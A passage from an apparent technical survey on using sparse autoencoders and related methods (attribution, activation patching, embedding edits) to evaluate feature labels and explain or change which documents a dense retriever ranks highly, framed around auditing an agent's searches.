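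The model found the intruder for 85.9% of features with k = 32, 82.9% with k = 48, 80.8% with k = 64 and 76.4% with k = 128, so the SAEs with better reconstruction had less coherent features. Park and colleagues ran the same test on the 768 coordinates of the original embedding, and the model succeeded only 46% of the time, far less often than with any of the SAEs.

This test never uses the label, so a feature with a bad label can still pass. It is also fairly easy. If nine passages are about kidney stones and the tenth is about car insurance, the model will find the intruder whether the feature stands for kidney stones, kidneys or medicine. An intruder about gallstones would show much more about what the feature responds to.

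### Predicting activation from the label

A direct test of a label is whether someone who knows only the label can predict which new texts activate the feature. Bouchacourt and Brison ran it as follows:

1. For each feature, they chose up to three texts in which it was among the 20 strongest features and up to three in which it was inactive. They excluded the texts used to write the label, and any other passage from the same articles.
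2. They gave MedGemma the label and one text at a time, and asked for the probability that the feature was active.
3. They computed the correlation between these probabilities and the truth, then averaged it over the features. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean that the label was no help.

The table shows the results for BGE embeddings with k = 64. The "raw examples" column gives the result when MedGemma received the activating texts instead of a label. All the labels came from CURE, the SAE's training corpus.

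| Corpus | Language-model label | Distinctive words | Raw examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| MIRIAD | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| NFCorpus | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| R2MED Biology | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The labels are only modestly informative. Given one active and one inactive text from CURE, MedGemma would rate the active one higher about 74% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On the other corpora, the figure was 62% to 68%, so an auditor who reuses labels on a new corpus should test them again. Word counts did almost as well as a language model, so they are an alternative that takes less compute.

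Some of the weakness may come from the predictor. MedGemma is a small model, and 76% of its answers were 0.1 or lower. A stronger model might predict more accurately from the same labels. Bouchacourt and Brison repeated the test with two other small models, and the correlations were again positive.

The labels were also less accurate for weaker activations. On CURE, the average predicted probability was 0.45 when the feature was among the five strongest in the text, but only 0.21 when it ranked between sixteenth and twentieth. With k = 64, most of the active features in a text rank below twentieth. An auditor can trust the labels at the top of a document's feature list more than those further down.

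The averages leave out the rarest features. Bouchacourt and Brison labelled only features that were active on at least five passages and five queries, and on CURE they scored 2,379 of the 3,072 features. The other 23% could include features that are active only on very unusual documents, and an auditor looking for planted text might care about those features most.

### Five clinicians

Bouchacourt and Brison also asked five medical experts to make the same kind of prediction. The experts saw 30 features, each with its description and one passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active in that passage. Their averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the features were active. They classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and in the other three they judged an active feature to be inactive.

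The 0.81 isn't comparable with the model's 0.44. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 that scored best in the automatic test, roughly the top 2.5%. Averaging five people's ratings also cancels out some individual errors. And the 0.81 is a single correlation across 30 passages, while the 0.44 is an average of separate correlations, each based on at most six texts.

The study shows that experts can use the best labels, but it can't show how well they would do with a typical one. Even for the best labels, the sample is only 30 answers. Since 27 were correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%.

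### Why balanced tests can mislead

Most of these tests use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, but in a real corpus nearly all texts are inactive for any given feature. With k = 64 and m = 3,072, the average feature is active on about 2% of texts. Suppose a label lets a reader classify 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive texts correctly. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the reader would pick out 180 of the 200 active texts, but also 980 of the 9,800 inactive ones. Only 16% of the chosen texts would activate the feature.

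This is a problem for an auditor who relies on a label to tell which documents have the feature. That auditor should look up the feature's activations instead. The problem matters less when the auditor starts from a document and reads the labels of its active features. In that case, the important figure is how often a label fits the texts on which its feature is active, and researchers should report it separately for strong and weak activations.

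### Identifying a document from its features

An auditor usually reads several labels together, so Park and colleagues tested whether a set of labels describes a document well enough for a person to recognise it. They sampled 600 passages and listed the features of each, with their activations weighted by rarity. Six machine learning graduate students who were not involved in the research saw each list next to the original passage and nine random ones, and chose the original 94.3% of the time.

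This sounds impressive, but random alternatives make the task easy. Suppose a student understands only one label on the list, and that label fits one passage in a hundred. The student picks a passage that fits, guessing if there are several. The expected success rate is

$$\frac{1-(1-0.01)^{10}}{10\times 0.01}\approx 0.96,$$

which is slightly higher than the students' actual score. The result shows that the labels usually convey a passage's general subject. It says little about whether they convey the details that distinguish two passages on the same subject.

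An auditor needs those details because the documents competing for the top five places are usually about the same thing. A harder version of the test would take the nine alternatives from the results of a single search. Park and colleagues also had people predict which of two documents the retriever would rank higher, but that task tests explanations of a ranking more than it tests the labels.

### Wrong, vague and duplicate labels

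Kang and colleagues give an example of a label that would confuse an auditor. It comes from a document that reports what people paid their divorce lawyers and how many issues they resolved "out of court and in court". The document's five strongest features include a sensible one for costs and another for government and law, but the fourth is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions".

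The feature probably responds to the word "court" in both its senses. If so, it activates consistently, and the retriever may not have confused divorce with tennis. But an auditor who saw this document in the results of a legal search might blame the retriever for an error that is only in the label. To find out, the auditor can read the activating texts, then embed new sentences about law courts and tennis courts and compare the activations.

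Some features seem to follow a word across its meanings. Park and colleagues found features labelled "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts" and "Polysemous term 'host' across diverse domains". Another feature, labelled "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", was active for a question about when fall starts. The label probably combines seasons and names because Summer and Autumn are also women's names.

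Other labels are accurate but too vague to be useful. Cai and colleagues give an example of a query and a document that are both about triangles and circles. Their plain SAE found only one feature in both, labelled "Step-by-step guides for technical tasks". That label could do well in a prediction test because it separates worked solutions from most other texts, but it doesn't mention geometry.

Two features can also share a label. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, features 4166 and 8306 are both labelled "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". One is active in the query and the other in a retrieved passage, so an auditor who compared labels instead of feature numbers would see a false match. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to test for this problem by checking whether a feature's description also fits unrelated features.

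### SAEs with random parts

Even an accurate label doesn't show that the SAE has found something the encoder uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. If an SAE that can't learn proper features still scores well, a high score is weak evidence that another SAE has learned them.

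They built three such baselines. The *Frozen Decoder* gives every feature a random direction and never changes it. The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* also starts with random directions, but lets each one move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at least 0.8. The *Frozen Encoder* fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and trains only the activation threshold and the directions.

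The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with about 160 active features per token. *Explained variance* is 1 minus the normalised error. The classification column shows how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a profession or a news topic. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing column shows whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

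| SAE | Explained variance | Classification with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels for the Soft-Frozen Decoder's features were almost as good as those for the trained SAE's. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each, then used the labels to predict which of 100 texts activated each feature. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 0.90 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

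The trained SAEs still had an advantage. Across three training runs and several models and layers, they had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline. They were significantly better at classification in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it is practically impossible for any of its random starting directions to have a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would require a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with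 such a feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, classification to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, which are still surprisingly high scores for directions that hardly moved.

Another explanation for the label results is that the encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is all a label test measures. So the high label scores don't mean that a language model can find a convincing pattern in pure noise. The Frozen Encoder comes closer to testing that, and its labels were much worse.

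The results do undermine the inference that a feature with a good label also has a meaningful direction. This matters in retrieval because a feature affects the score through its direction. The label "kidney stones" may correctly describe when a feature is active, even if the feature's direction is only useful for reconstructing the embedding. Testing the direction requires changing the embedding itself.

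Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data. They created vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. If the same is true of retriever embeddings, a dictionary could describe everyday documents well but strange ones inaccurately.

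All these experiments used artificial vectors or the token states of language models, so the numbers may not carry over to pooled embeddings. The closest evidence comes from Cai and colleagues, who compared the labels from Xetrieval, their method with feature elicitors, with those from an untrained SAE and a plain trained one. Qwen3-32B predicted activations more accurately from Xetrieval's labels than from either SAE's.

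This makes it unlikely that Xetrieval's labels are good only because the labelling model is good at finding patterns. But an untrained SAE is easier to beat than the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which learns to reconstruct its inputs. An auditor could train all three of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines on the retriever's embeddings. If each took as long to train as Park and colleagues' SAE, this would add about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card.

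### Split, absorbed and unstable features

*Splitting* spreads one concept over several features. A corpus might have separate features for treating, preventing and diagnosing kidney stones, with none for kidney stones in general. An auditor who searched using only the treatment feature would miss many relevant documents. To measure how much the subject contributes to a score, the auditor has to identify all the features it is split across and add up their contributions.

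Absorption creates exceptions to a label. If the "kidney stones" feature is active in place of the "kidney disease" feature, the broader label is wrong for texts about kidney stones. A test with random inactive texts would rarely include such a text, so the label could still score high. Bouchacourt and Brison's example may show a mild case, though two passages are too few to be sure. The passage entirely about kidney stones had an activation of 0.078 on "kidney disease", while a passage that mentioned them only in passing had 0.270.

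Features can also change from one training run to the next, because SAE training starts from random weights and different sets of directions can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity among the known limitations of SAEs, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Feature 206 in one run has no connection with feature 206 in another, so an auditor who retrains the SAE has to at least label its features again.

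To check whether features are stable, an auditor can train the SAE twice with different random starting weights. For each feature in the first dictionary, the auditor finds the direction in the second that has the highest cosine similarity to it. A feature with a close match is less likely to be an accident of one run, and an explanation that depends on features without a match deserves less trust. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that finding a feature repeatedly does not prove that its label is right.

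### What an inactive feature shows

Even without absorption, a feature can be inactive on a document that covers its topic. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, a passage recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months for patients taking retinoids. The features "laboratory" and "surveillance" were both exactly zero. The passage is about laboratory monitoring, but it contains neither of those words.

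An embedding can also point along a feature's direction when the feature is inactive, as Cai and colleagues note. Suppose the directions for "kidney stones" and "kidney disease" have a cosine of 0.6, and a document activates only "kidney stones", with a strength of 0.5. Leaving out the SAE's fixed offset, the document's reconstructed embedding extends 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along the "kidney disease" direction. The document would therefore score higher for a query about kidney disease, even if the query and document share no active feature.

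An auditor can check whether an embedding contains a particular topic by measuring the embedding along the feature's direction, looking for related features that are active, and comparing the embedding with that of the same text without the relevant sentences. For a topic known in advance, a classifier trained on whole embeddings often works better, since it can use information that the SAE splits up or discards.

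### How much evidence a claim needs

Auditors use features to support several kinds of claim, and a good label is enough to support only one of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues set out what counts as weak, moderate and stronger evidence for each kind.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | A few activating texts that fit the label | The label predicts activation on unseen active and inactive texts | It also works on near misses and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
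| The feature predicts something, such as whether a document is planted | A correlation in the data used to find the feature | Good predictions on new data, compared with a suitable baseline | The predictions hold in new settings, competing methods had the same information, and checks found no leaks or confounding factors |
| The model uses the feature | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs | A targeted change to the feature has the expected effect | The effect survives controls for reconstruction error, matches changes in the text's meaning, and has no better explanation |
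| Changing the feature gives useful control | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with side effects measured | The method beats other forms of control under equal conditions, and its effects are robust and lasting |

By this standard, Bouchacourt and Brison's test provides moderate evidence that many labels are accurate on the training corpus, but a score based on six texts is too noisy to certify any single label. Before relying on a feature in an important case, an auditor should test its label on a few dozen new texts from the agent's own corpus. For the label "kidney stones", these should include passages about gallstones, kidney transplants and stones in buildings, and passages that describe kidney stones without using the phrase.

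## Explaining why a document was retrieved

An auditor who trusts the labels can explain a retrieval by listing the features active in both the query and the document. This list is easy to read, but it accounts for only part of the similarity score, and the rest can determine which of two documents ranks higher.

### What the similarity score contains

An SAE describes each embedding as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions, with some error left over. Write q for the query's embedding and d for the document's:

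$$q=b+\sum_i u_i w_i+e_q,\qquad d=b+\sum_j v_j w_j+e_d$$

Here b is the offset, w_i is the direction of feature i (with length one), u_i and v_i are the feature's activations in the query and the document, and e_q and e_d are the reconstruction errors. Multiplying the two sums gives the dot product, which is also the cosine similarity if the embeddings have length one:

$$\begin{aligned}q\cdot d=\;&\sum_i u_i v_i &&\text{(shared features)}\\&+\sum_{i\neq j}u_i v_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j) &&\text{(different features with overlapping directions)}\\&+b\cdot b+b\cdot\sum_i u_i w_i+b\cdot\sum_j v_j w_j &&\text{(offset)}\\&+\hat q\cdot e_d+e_q\cdot\hat d+e_q\cdot e_d &&\text{(error)}\end{aligned}$$

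A list of shared features covers only the first line.

Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The query activates only feature 1 and the document only feature 2, each with a strength of 1, and there is no offset or error. They share no feature, so the first line is zero. But their cosine similarity is the dot product of the two directions, 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6.

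A document that does share a feature with the query can rank below this one. If feature 3 points along a third dimension, at right angles to the other two features, a document with activations of 0.5 on feature 1 and 0.87 on feature 3 has a cosine of only 0.5 with the query. The list of shared features would be empty for the first-ranked document and would contain feature 1 for the second.

The second line also contains far more products than the first. If a query and a document each have 64 active features and share 10 of them, there are 10 products of shared features and 4,086 products of different features. If the features' directions were random in 1,024 dimensions, those 4,086 products would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a total of about 0.03 for sparse codes of length one. But learned features for related subjects can point in similar directions, and then their products add up.

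The offset matters most for encoders that place all texts in roughly the same direction. If random texts have an average cosine of 0.64 and the offset is the average embedding, b·b alone is 0.64. Most of a cosine of 0.75 then comes from what all texts have in common. The b·b term is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last offset term can change the ranking by raising the score of a planted document that points along the common direction, even if the document shares no feature with the query.

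The error can also be large. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, the SAE with k = 32 had a normalised error of 0.19, so an error vector was typically about √0.19 ≈ 0.44 times as long as the embedding's distance from the average. If the query and the document both mention a rare name for which the SAE has no feature, their errors may point the same way and raise the score. The list of shared features would then leave out the reason for the match.

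An auditor who has both embeddings can calculate all four lines exactly and report how much of the score comes from the shared features. To explain why one document outranked another, the auditor should subtract the second document's terms from the first's. This cancels anything the two documents have in common, such as a strong feature that every search result shares.

A system that ranks by sparse codes, such as Bouchacourt and Brison's medical search, uses only the first line, so it can rank documents differently from the original embeddings. For example, Clavié and colleagues found that applying BM25 to SAE features can give better results than the same model's similarity score.

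### Can people predict the ranking?

If shared features usually supply most of the difference between two scores, a person who sees them should be able to predict which document the retriever ranks higher. Park and colleagues tested this with the six graduate students who had matched feature lists to passages. Each task showed a query and two passages. It listed the features of all three with their activations, weighted by rarity, and highlighted the shared features. The students chose the passage they thought the retriever had ranked higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

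The 600 pairs came from two sets of web searches, and "retrieved" here means ranked in the top 1,000.

| Pair | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both retrieved | 90.3% |
| A relevant passage that was retrieved and one that was not | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage that was retrieved and a relevant one that was not | 92.1% |

In one task, the query was about the weather in Jamaica. One passage gave April temperatures for Montego Bay, and the other described Jamaica's rainy season in October. The query's strongest feature, "year-round tropical warm humid climate", had an activation of 9.29 in the October passage and 3.65 in the April one. The October passage also shared a feature for seasonal weather patterns with the query, so its features clearly match the query better.

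The students could also read the passages, and Park and colleagues report no comparison with students who saw only the text. Some of the correct answers may therefore have come from judging which passage fitted the query better. The last row of the table is the best evidence that the features helped, because a student who chose the relevant passage would have been wrong every time. But the relevant passages that the retriever missed in those cases may have been hard to recognize as relevant.

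The test was also easier than most audits, because its two passages could be hundreds of places apart in the top 1,000, while an auditor may need to know why a document ranked fifth rather than sixth. The rarity weights also hide common features that still count towards the retriever's score.

Park and colleagues' account of a failed search shows how a plausible explanation can go wrong. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", the retriever ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the first 1,000. Park and colleagues point out that the query and the wrong passage share a feature for the immune system, while the correct passage activates a feature for viruses needing host cells that the query does not activate.

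But the correct passage also shares strong features with the query. The products of the listed activations add up to about 34.5 for the correct passage, from "pathogens" and "living", and 29.4 for the wrong one, from "pathogens", "immune system" and "single-celled organisms". These totals aren't the retriever's scores, because they include the rarity weights and leave out weaker features, but they show that the immune-system feature isn't enough to explain the error. The cause could be in the weaker features or in any of the other three lines of the formula.

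### Erasing features from the embedding

A stronger test changes the document's original embedding and measures what happens to the score. Cai and colleagues did this for groups of features. If S is the group, the two edits are

$$d_{\text{erased}}=d-\Pi_S(d-b),\qquad d_{\text{kept}}=b+\Pi_S(d-b)$$

where Π_S(d − b) is the part of the embedding, measured from the offset, that the directions in S can reproduce. *Erasure* removes that part, and *retention* removes everything else. Cai and colleagues then scaled the edited embedding to length one and compared it with the unchanged query.

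The test used seven datasets, including web questions, news, tweets and arguments. For each query, it used up to four documents sampled from the 32 most similar. The paper's method, Xetrieval, uses feature elicitors. The test compared it with a plain SAE, using the same number of features from each for every query-document pair. The control edits changed features that were active in the document but not shared with the query.

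On all seven datasets, erasing Xetrieval's shared features lowered the similarity, and keeping only those features raised it. Both effects were larger on average than with the plain SAE. The control features had the opposite effects.

This shows that the shared features' directions contribute to the score of the original embedding, not just to that of the SAE's reconstruction. For a fixed query, the score depends only on the document's embedding, so the edit shows causation only in the narrow sense that the retriever would have computed a lower score without that component.

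However, simple geometry would produce the same pattern. Suppose the query lies along one direction, and the document has 0.8 of that direction and 0.6 of another at right angles to it. Their cosine is 0.8. Erasing the shared direction from the document reduces the cosine to 0, and keeping only that direction raises it to 1. For the other direction, the two results are swapped. Any group of directions that together lie close to the query's embedding would do well on this test. The best possible "feature" would be the query's embedding itself, which wouldn't explain why the document was retrieved.

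A larger effect therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation. Xetrieval may also have had an advantage over the plain SAE, even though both used the same number of features. The plain SAE used every feature it found in both texts, while Xetrieval used the strongest features from a longer list, ranked partly by their activation in the query.

The test also doesn't measure the effect of single features, because Cai and colleagues edited each group as a whole. Some features in a group may be active only in the elicited views, and we can't tell from the group's effect whether those features contributed. It is possible to edit one direction at a time, but when directions overlap, erasing one feature also removes part of another. In the example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), erasing feature 1 from a document that uses only feature 2 reduces its cosine with the query from 0.6 to 0.

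They also did not edit any text or measure any ranks. For an important case, an auditor could erase one feature, search the index again and record how far the document falls in the ranking. The auditor could then rewrite the sentence that seems to activate the feature and embed the document again. If the feature's activation and the document's rank both drop, the explanation connects the text to the result. An unrelated edit of similar length would show how much of the drop comes from editing the document at all.

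### Two medical searches

Bouchacourt and Brison use features to explain two example searches in detail, one that succeeded and one that failed. In the kidney-stone search, the sixth-ranked passage came from a study of hyperparathyroidism, a gland disorder. Patients with kidney stones were only a small group in that study, so the passage couldn't answer the question.

The failed search was for what laboratory monitoring newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. The fourth-ranked passage was about monitoring acne patients and never mentioned children. The correct passage, from a review of a severe skin disease present from birth, ranked 23rd. It gave the testing schedule near the end, after a long discussion of survival.

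Each contribution below is the query's activation multiplied by the passage's. The four features shown for each search are those that most separate the two passages.

| Search | Feature | Query's activation | Contribution, higher-ranked passage | Contribution, lower-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stones (1st and 6th) | Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| | Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
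| | Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| | Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Retinoids (4th and 23rd) | Retinoids | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| | Laboratory | 0.183 | 0.056 | 0 |
| | Surveillance | 0.220 | 0.050 | 0 |
| | Infant health | 0.400 | 0 | 0.044 |

For the kidney-stone search, the four features account for 77% of the first passage's cosine and 76% of the sixth's, which implies cosines of about 0.77 and 0.56. They explain 0.17 of the 0.21 gap between the two cosines, mostly through "quality of life" and "kidney stones". This is a good explanation, but the label "pandemic impact" is odd because neither passage mentions a pandemic. That feature probably responds to impacts more generally.

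The retinoid search failed although the query activated "infant health" as strongly as "retinoids". The correct passage activated "infant health" only weakly, at 0.109, so the feature added just 0.044 to that passage's score, less than "laboratory" alone added to the wrong passage's score. With everything else unchanged, the correct passage would have needed an activation of roughly 0.3 on "infant health" to match the wrong passage's score. An agent that reads five documents would have seen advice for acne patients and missed the advice for newborns.

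This explanation is less complete than the first. The four features account for 53% of the wrong passage's cosine and 35% of the correct one's, which implies total cosines of about 0.48 and 0.41. The four features favour the wrong passage by 0.11, but the total gap is about 0.08, so the other features must slightly favour the correct passage. An auditor who looked only at these four features would overestimate the gap.

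All these percentages describe a ranking by sparse codes. They don't explain how the underlying encoder, BGE, would rank the passages, because its score also includes the other three lines of the formula. Training the SAE with human relevance labels makes the two rankings differ more.

Another of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how much the two rankings can differ. For the query "Is smoking during pregnancy harmful to child and mother?", BGE's original embeddings rank a passage about birth defects first and a passage about smoking during pregnancy 12th. The sparse codes rank them sixth and second, respectively. The five features that Bouchacourt and Brison list contribute 0.461 to the birth-defects passage and 0.567 to the smoking passage. These contributions explain the sparse ranking well, but they imply the opposite order from the original ranking.

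### Attributing the score to words

Features show which subjects a document matched on, but they don't show which words in the document were responsible. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, divide a similarity score among pairs of words, one from each text. (A Siamese encoder processes two texts separately and compares the results, as a dense retriever does.)

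Their method starts from a reference text made of padding, placeholder tokens without content. It subtracts the padding's embedding from every other embedding, so that the padding scores zero against any text. It then moves in small steps from the padding to the real text and measures at each step how sensitive the embedding is to each input number. Averaging these sensitivities gives a matrix J for each text. The contribution of input number i in text a and input number j in text c is

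$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^{\top}J_c)_{ij}\,(c-r_c)_j$$

where r_a and r_c are the padding inputs. Adding up the numbers that belong to each token gives a table with one row per token of the first text and one column per token of the second. With enough steps, the whole table adds up to the score, so unlike a list of shared features it leaves nothing out.

The table can also contain negative values. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered the similarity. Möller and colleagues found that 38% of the contributions in the best model were negative at the encoder's eleventh layer. An SAE with only non-negative activations cannot directly show that a particular word lowered the similarity.

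A few bright cells in such a table don't reliably explain the score. Möller and colleagues found that the largest 5% of contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative values partly cancel. They had to include at least 78% of the token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. A ten-token query and an 800-token document have 8,000 pairs, so an auditor would probably add up the contributions for each sentence.

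Exact attribution also requires fine-tuning the encoder to work with the shifted embeddings, so an auditor would be explaining a slightly different model from the one the agent uses. The best adjusted model scored 1.7 points lower than its ordinary version on a benchmark of sentence similarity. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a later approximate version of the method that works on unmodified models and correlates well enough with the exact one.

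Word pairs and features complement each other. The table can identify the sentence about liver tests, and the features can indicate whether the encoder treated that sentence as laboratory work or as liver disease. Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which pairs matter "but not why".

### Reading an embedding as words

Another method describes an embedding in words without training an SAE. Many retrievers were built from BERT, which was originally trained to fill in missing words. BERT's last component, the *language-modelling head*, turns a vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, fed the embeddings of queries and passages into this head. Retrieval training hadn't used the head, so the output wasn't guaranteed to make sense.

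The top-ranked words for the embedding of the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?" included "justices" and "nine", which is the answer. The retriever had in effect added useful search terms to the question. Across the Natural Questions dataset, 63% of the tokens that a question shared with its correct passage were among the top 20 for the question's embedding, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage's. Before retrieval training, the figures were 16% and 8%.

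These word lists can show what an embedding is missing, which a list of active features cannot easily do. One passage gave Michael Jack's birthplace, but "michael" ranked low for the passage's embedding, and the retriever missed the passage when the question was where he was born. Ram and colleagues call this *token amnesia*. They examined questions for which BM25 had found a correct passage in its top five. The words shared by the question and that passage tended to rank lower in the passage's list when the dense retriever missed the passage.

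To test the diagnosis, the researchers added a weighted sum of word vectors to each embedding, with more weight on rare words. For the original Dense Passage Retrieval model, the share of named-entity questions with a correct passage in the top 20 results rose from 49.7% to 65.4%. This supports the idea that the embeddings lacked information about exact words. But the fix added all of a text's words, including those the embedding already represented well, so the improvement doesn't prove that a forgotten name caused any particular failure.

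This method is especially useful to auditors for names, because an SAE is unlikely to have a feature for every little-known person, while the vocabulary contains tokens that can spell most names. It also requires no training or labeling. However, the word probabilities don't add up to the similarity score, and a single token such as "court" is as ambiguous as some feature labels. The auditor also needs the head from the model the retriever was built on. Ram and colleagues tested only BERT-sized encoders, so their results may not hold for large modern retrievers.

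### Tests inside the encoder

None of the methods so far explain how the encoder computed an embedding. Researchers can investigate this with *activation patching*, which means copying one internal value from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) used it in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* to study why repeating a query word raises a document's score.

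They worked with TAS-B, a small encoder with six layers. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two copies of a passage about snowfall in New York. They added the word "snowfall" to the end of one copy and the filler word "a" to the end of the other, so that both had the same length. They ran the encoder on both and recorded its internal values. Then they ran it again on the copy with the filler word, replacing one internal value with the corresponding value from the other copy. The measure was

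$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{score after patching}-\text{score with filler}}{\text{score with repeated word}-\text{score with filler}}$$

An effect of 1 means the single replacement reproduced the whole benefit of the extra word, and 0 means it made no difference. Measuring the effect for each component shows where the encoder processes the repetition.

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff found that in the early layers, some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) respond to repeated words and pass a signal to heads in later layers. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the signal reaches the token whose final state becomes the embedding, with the strongest effect in layer 5. This gives a mechanism for the kind of repetition bias that can push a useless page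 up the rankings. An SAE trained on the finished embedding might show a stronger "snowfall" feature, but it couldn't show that repetition had made it stronger.

Patching also provides better evidence of cause than probing does. A probe can show that an internal state contains information about word counts, but the encoder might never use that information. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) notes that such a result is only a correlation.

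The main drawback of patching is that researchers need a hypothesis and carefully matched documents. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff also chose the 100 queries whose scores changed most when they edited the documents, so the same heads may matter less in ordinary searches. Each replacement also requires another run of the model, which is partly why they chose such a small encoder.

If a reranker determined the order of the results, document embeddings won't explain that order, but related methods can help. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) studies how a cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, computes relevance. It uses *path patching*, which follows an effect along particular connections between the model's components.

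When a system rewrites an agent's query, the text it adds may be the reason a document was retrieved. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains a separate SAE on each layer of a retriever and compares the sparse codes of a query with and without the added text. An auditor could use the same comparison to see which features the rewriting introduced and at which layer they first appeared. The auditor could then rerun the search with the agent's original query to check whether the document is still retrieved.

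## Changing what is retrieved through sparse features

An overseer who knows which features raised a document's score can try changing them, for example to make a medical search give more weight to the patient's age. One method edits a few features in an embedding and keeps the existing dense index. Another builds a new retriever that ranks documents by their sparse codes. Both can change what an agent reads, but researchers have tested them far more on promoting a topic than on excluding one.

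### Editing an embedding without replacing it

Suppose an operator wants to change a query's sparse code from z to z′. The obvious way is to decode z′ with the SAE and search with the result. But the decoded vector lacks everything the SAE failed to rebuild, so the search results can change even if z′ is identical to z. Adding the reconstruction error back fixes this:

$$x'=W_{\text{dec}}\,z'+b_{\text{pre}}+(x-\hat{x})=x+W_{\text{dec}}\,(z'-z)$$

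Here x is the original embedding and x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre is its reconstruction. If the operator changes only feature i, by δ, the edited embedding is x′ = x + δw_i, where w_i is the feature's direction.

When an experiment searches with decoded vectors, its results combine the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, reconstruction alone lowered BGE's MRR on MS MARCO by 17% at k = 32. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one isolates the effect of the edit, but that effect is then measured in a system that already retrieves worse than the one the agent uses.

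For example, if the operator adds 0.5 times the feature's direction (0.6, 0.8) to the query (1, 0), the edited query is (1.3, 0.4). The query's cosine with a document at (0.6, 0.8) rises from 0.60 to 0.81, as intended. Its cosine with an unrelated document at (0, 1) also rises, from 0 to 0.29, because the feature's direction points partly towards that document. Its cosine with a document at (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.96.

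For any document d, the dot product with the edited query is

$$q'\cdot d=q\cdot d+\delta\,(w_i\cdot d).$$

The last term depends on how far the document's embedding extends along the feature's direction, whether or not the feature is active in the document's sparse code. To find which documents an edit will promote, an operator should therefore compute w_i · d for the whole index instead of looking up the feature's activations.

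Editing a query changes the vector for one search without changing the index, while editing a document changes its stored vector and so affects its rank for every later query.

### Promoting documents already known to be relevant

Kang and colleagues edited both documents and queries. For the document edits, they amplified each query's strongest feature in the documents that people had marked as relevant. For the query edits, they amplified the feature most active in the relevant documents. They started with a change of 0.0004, doubled it at each step, and searched with decoded vectors throughout.

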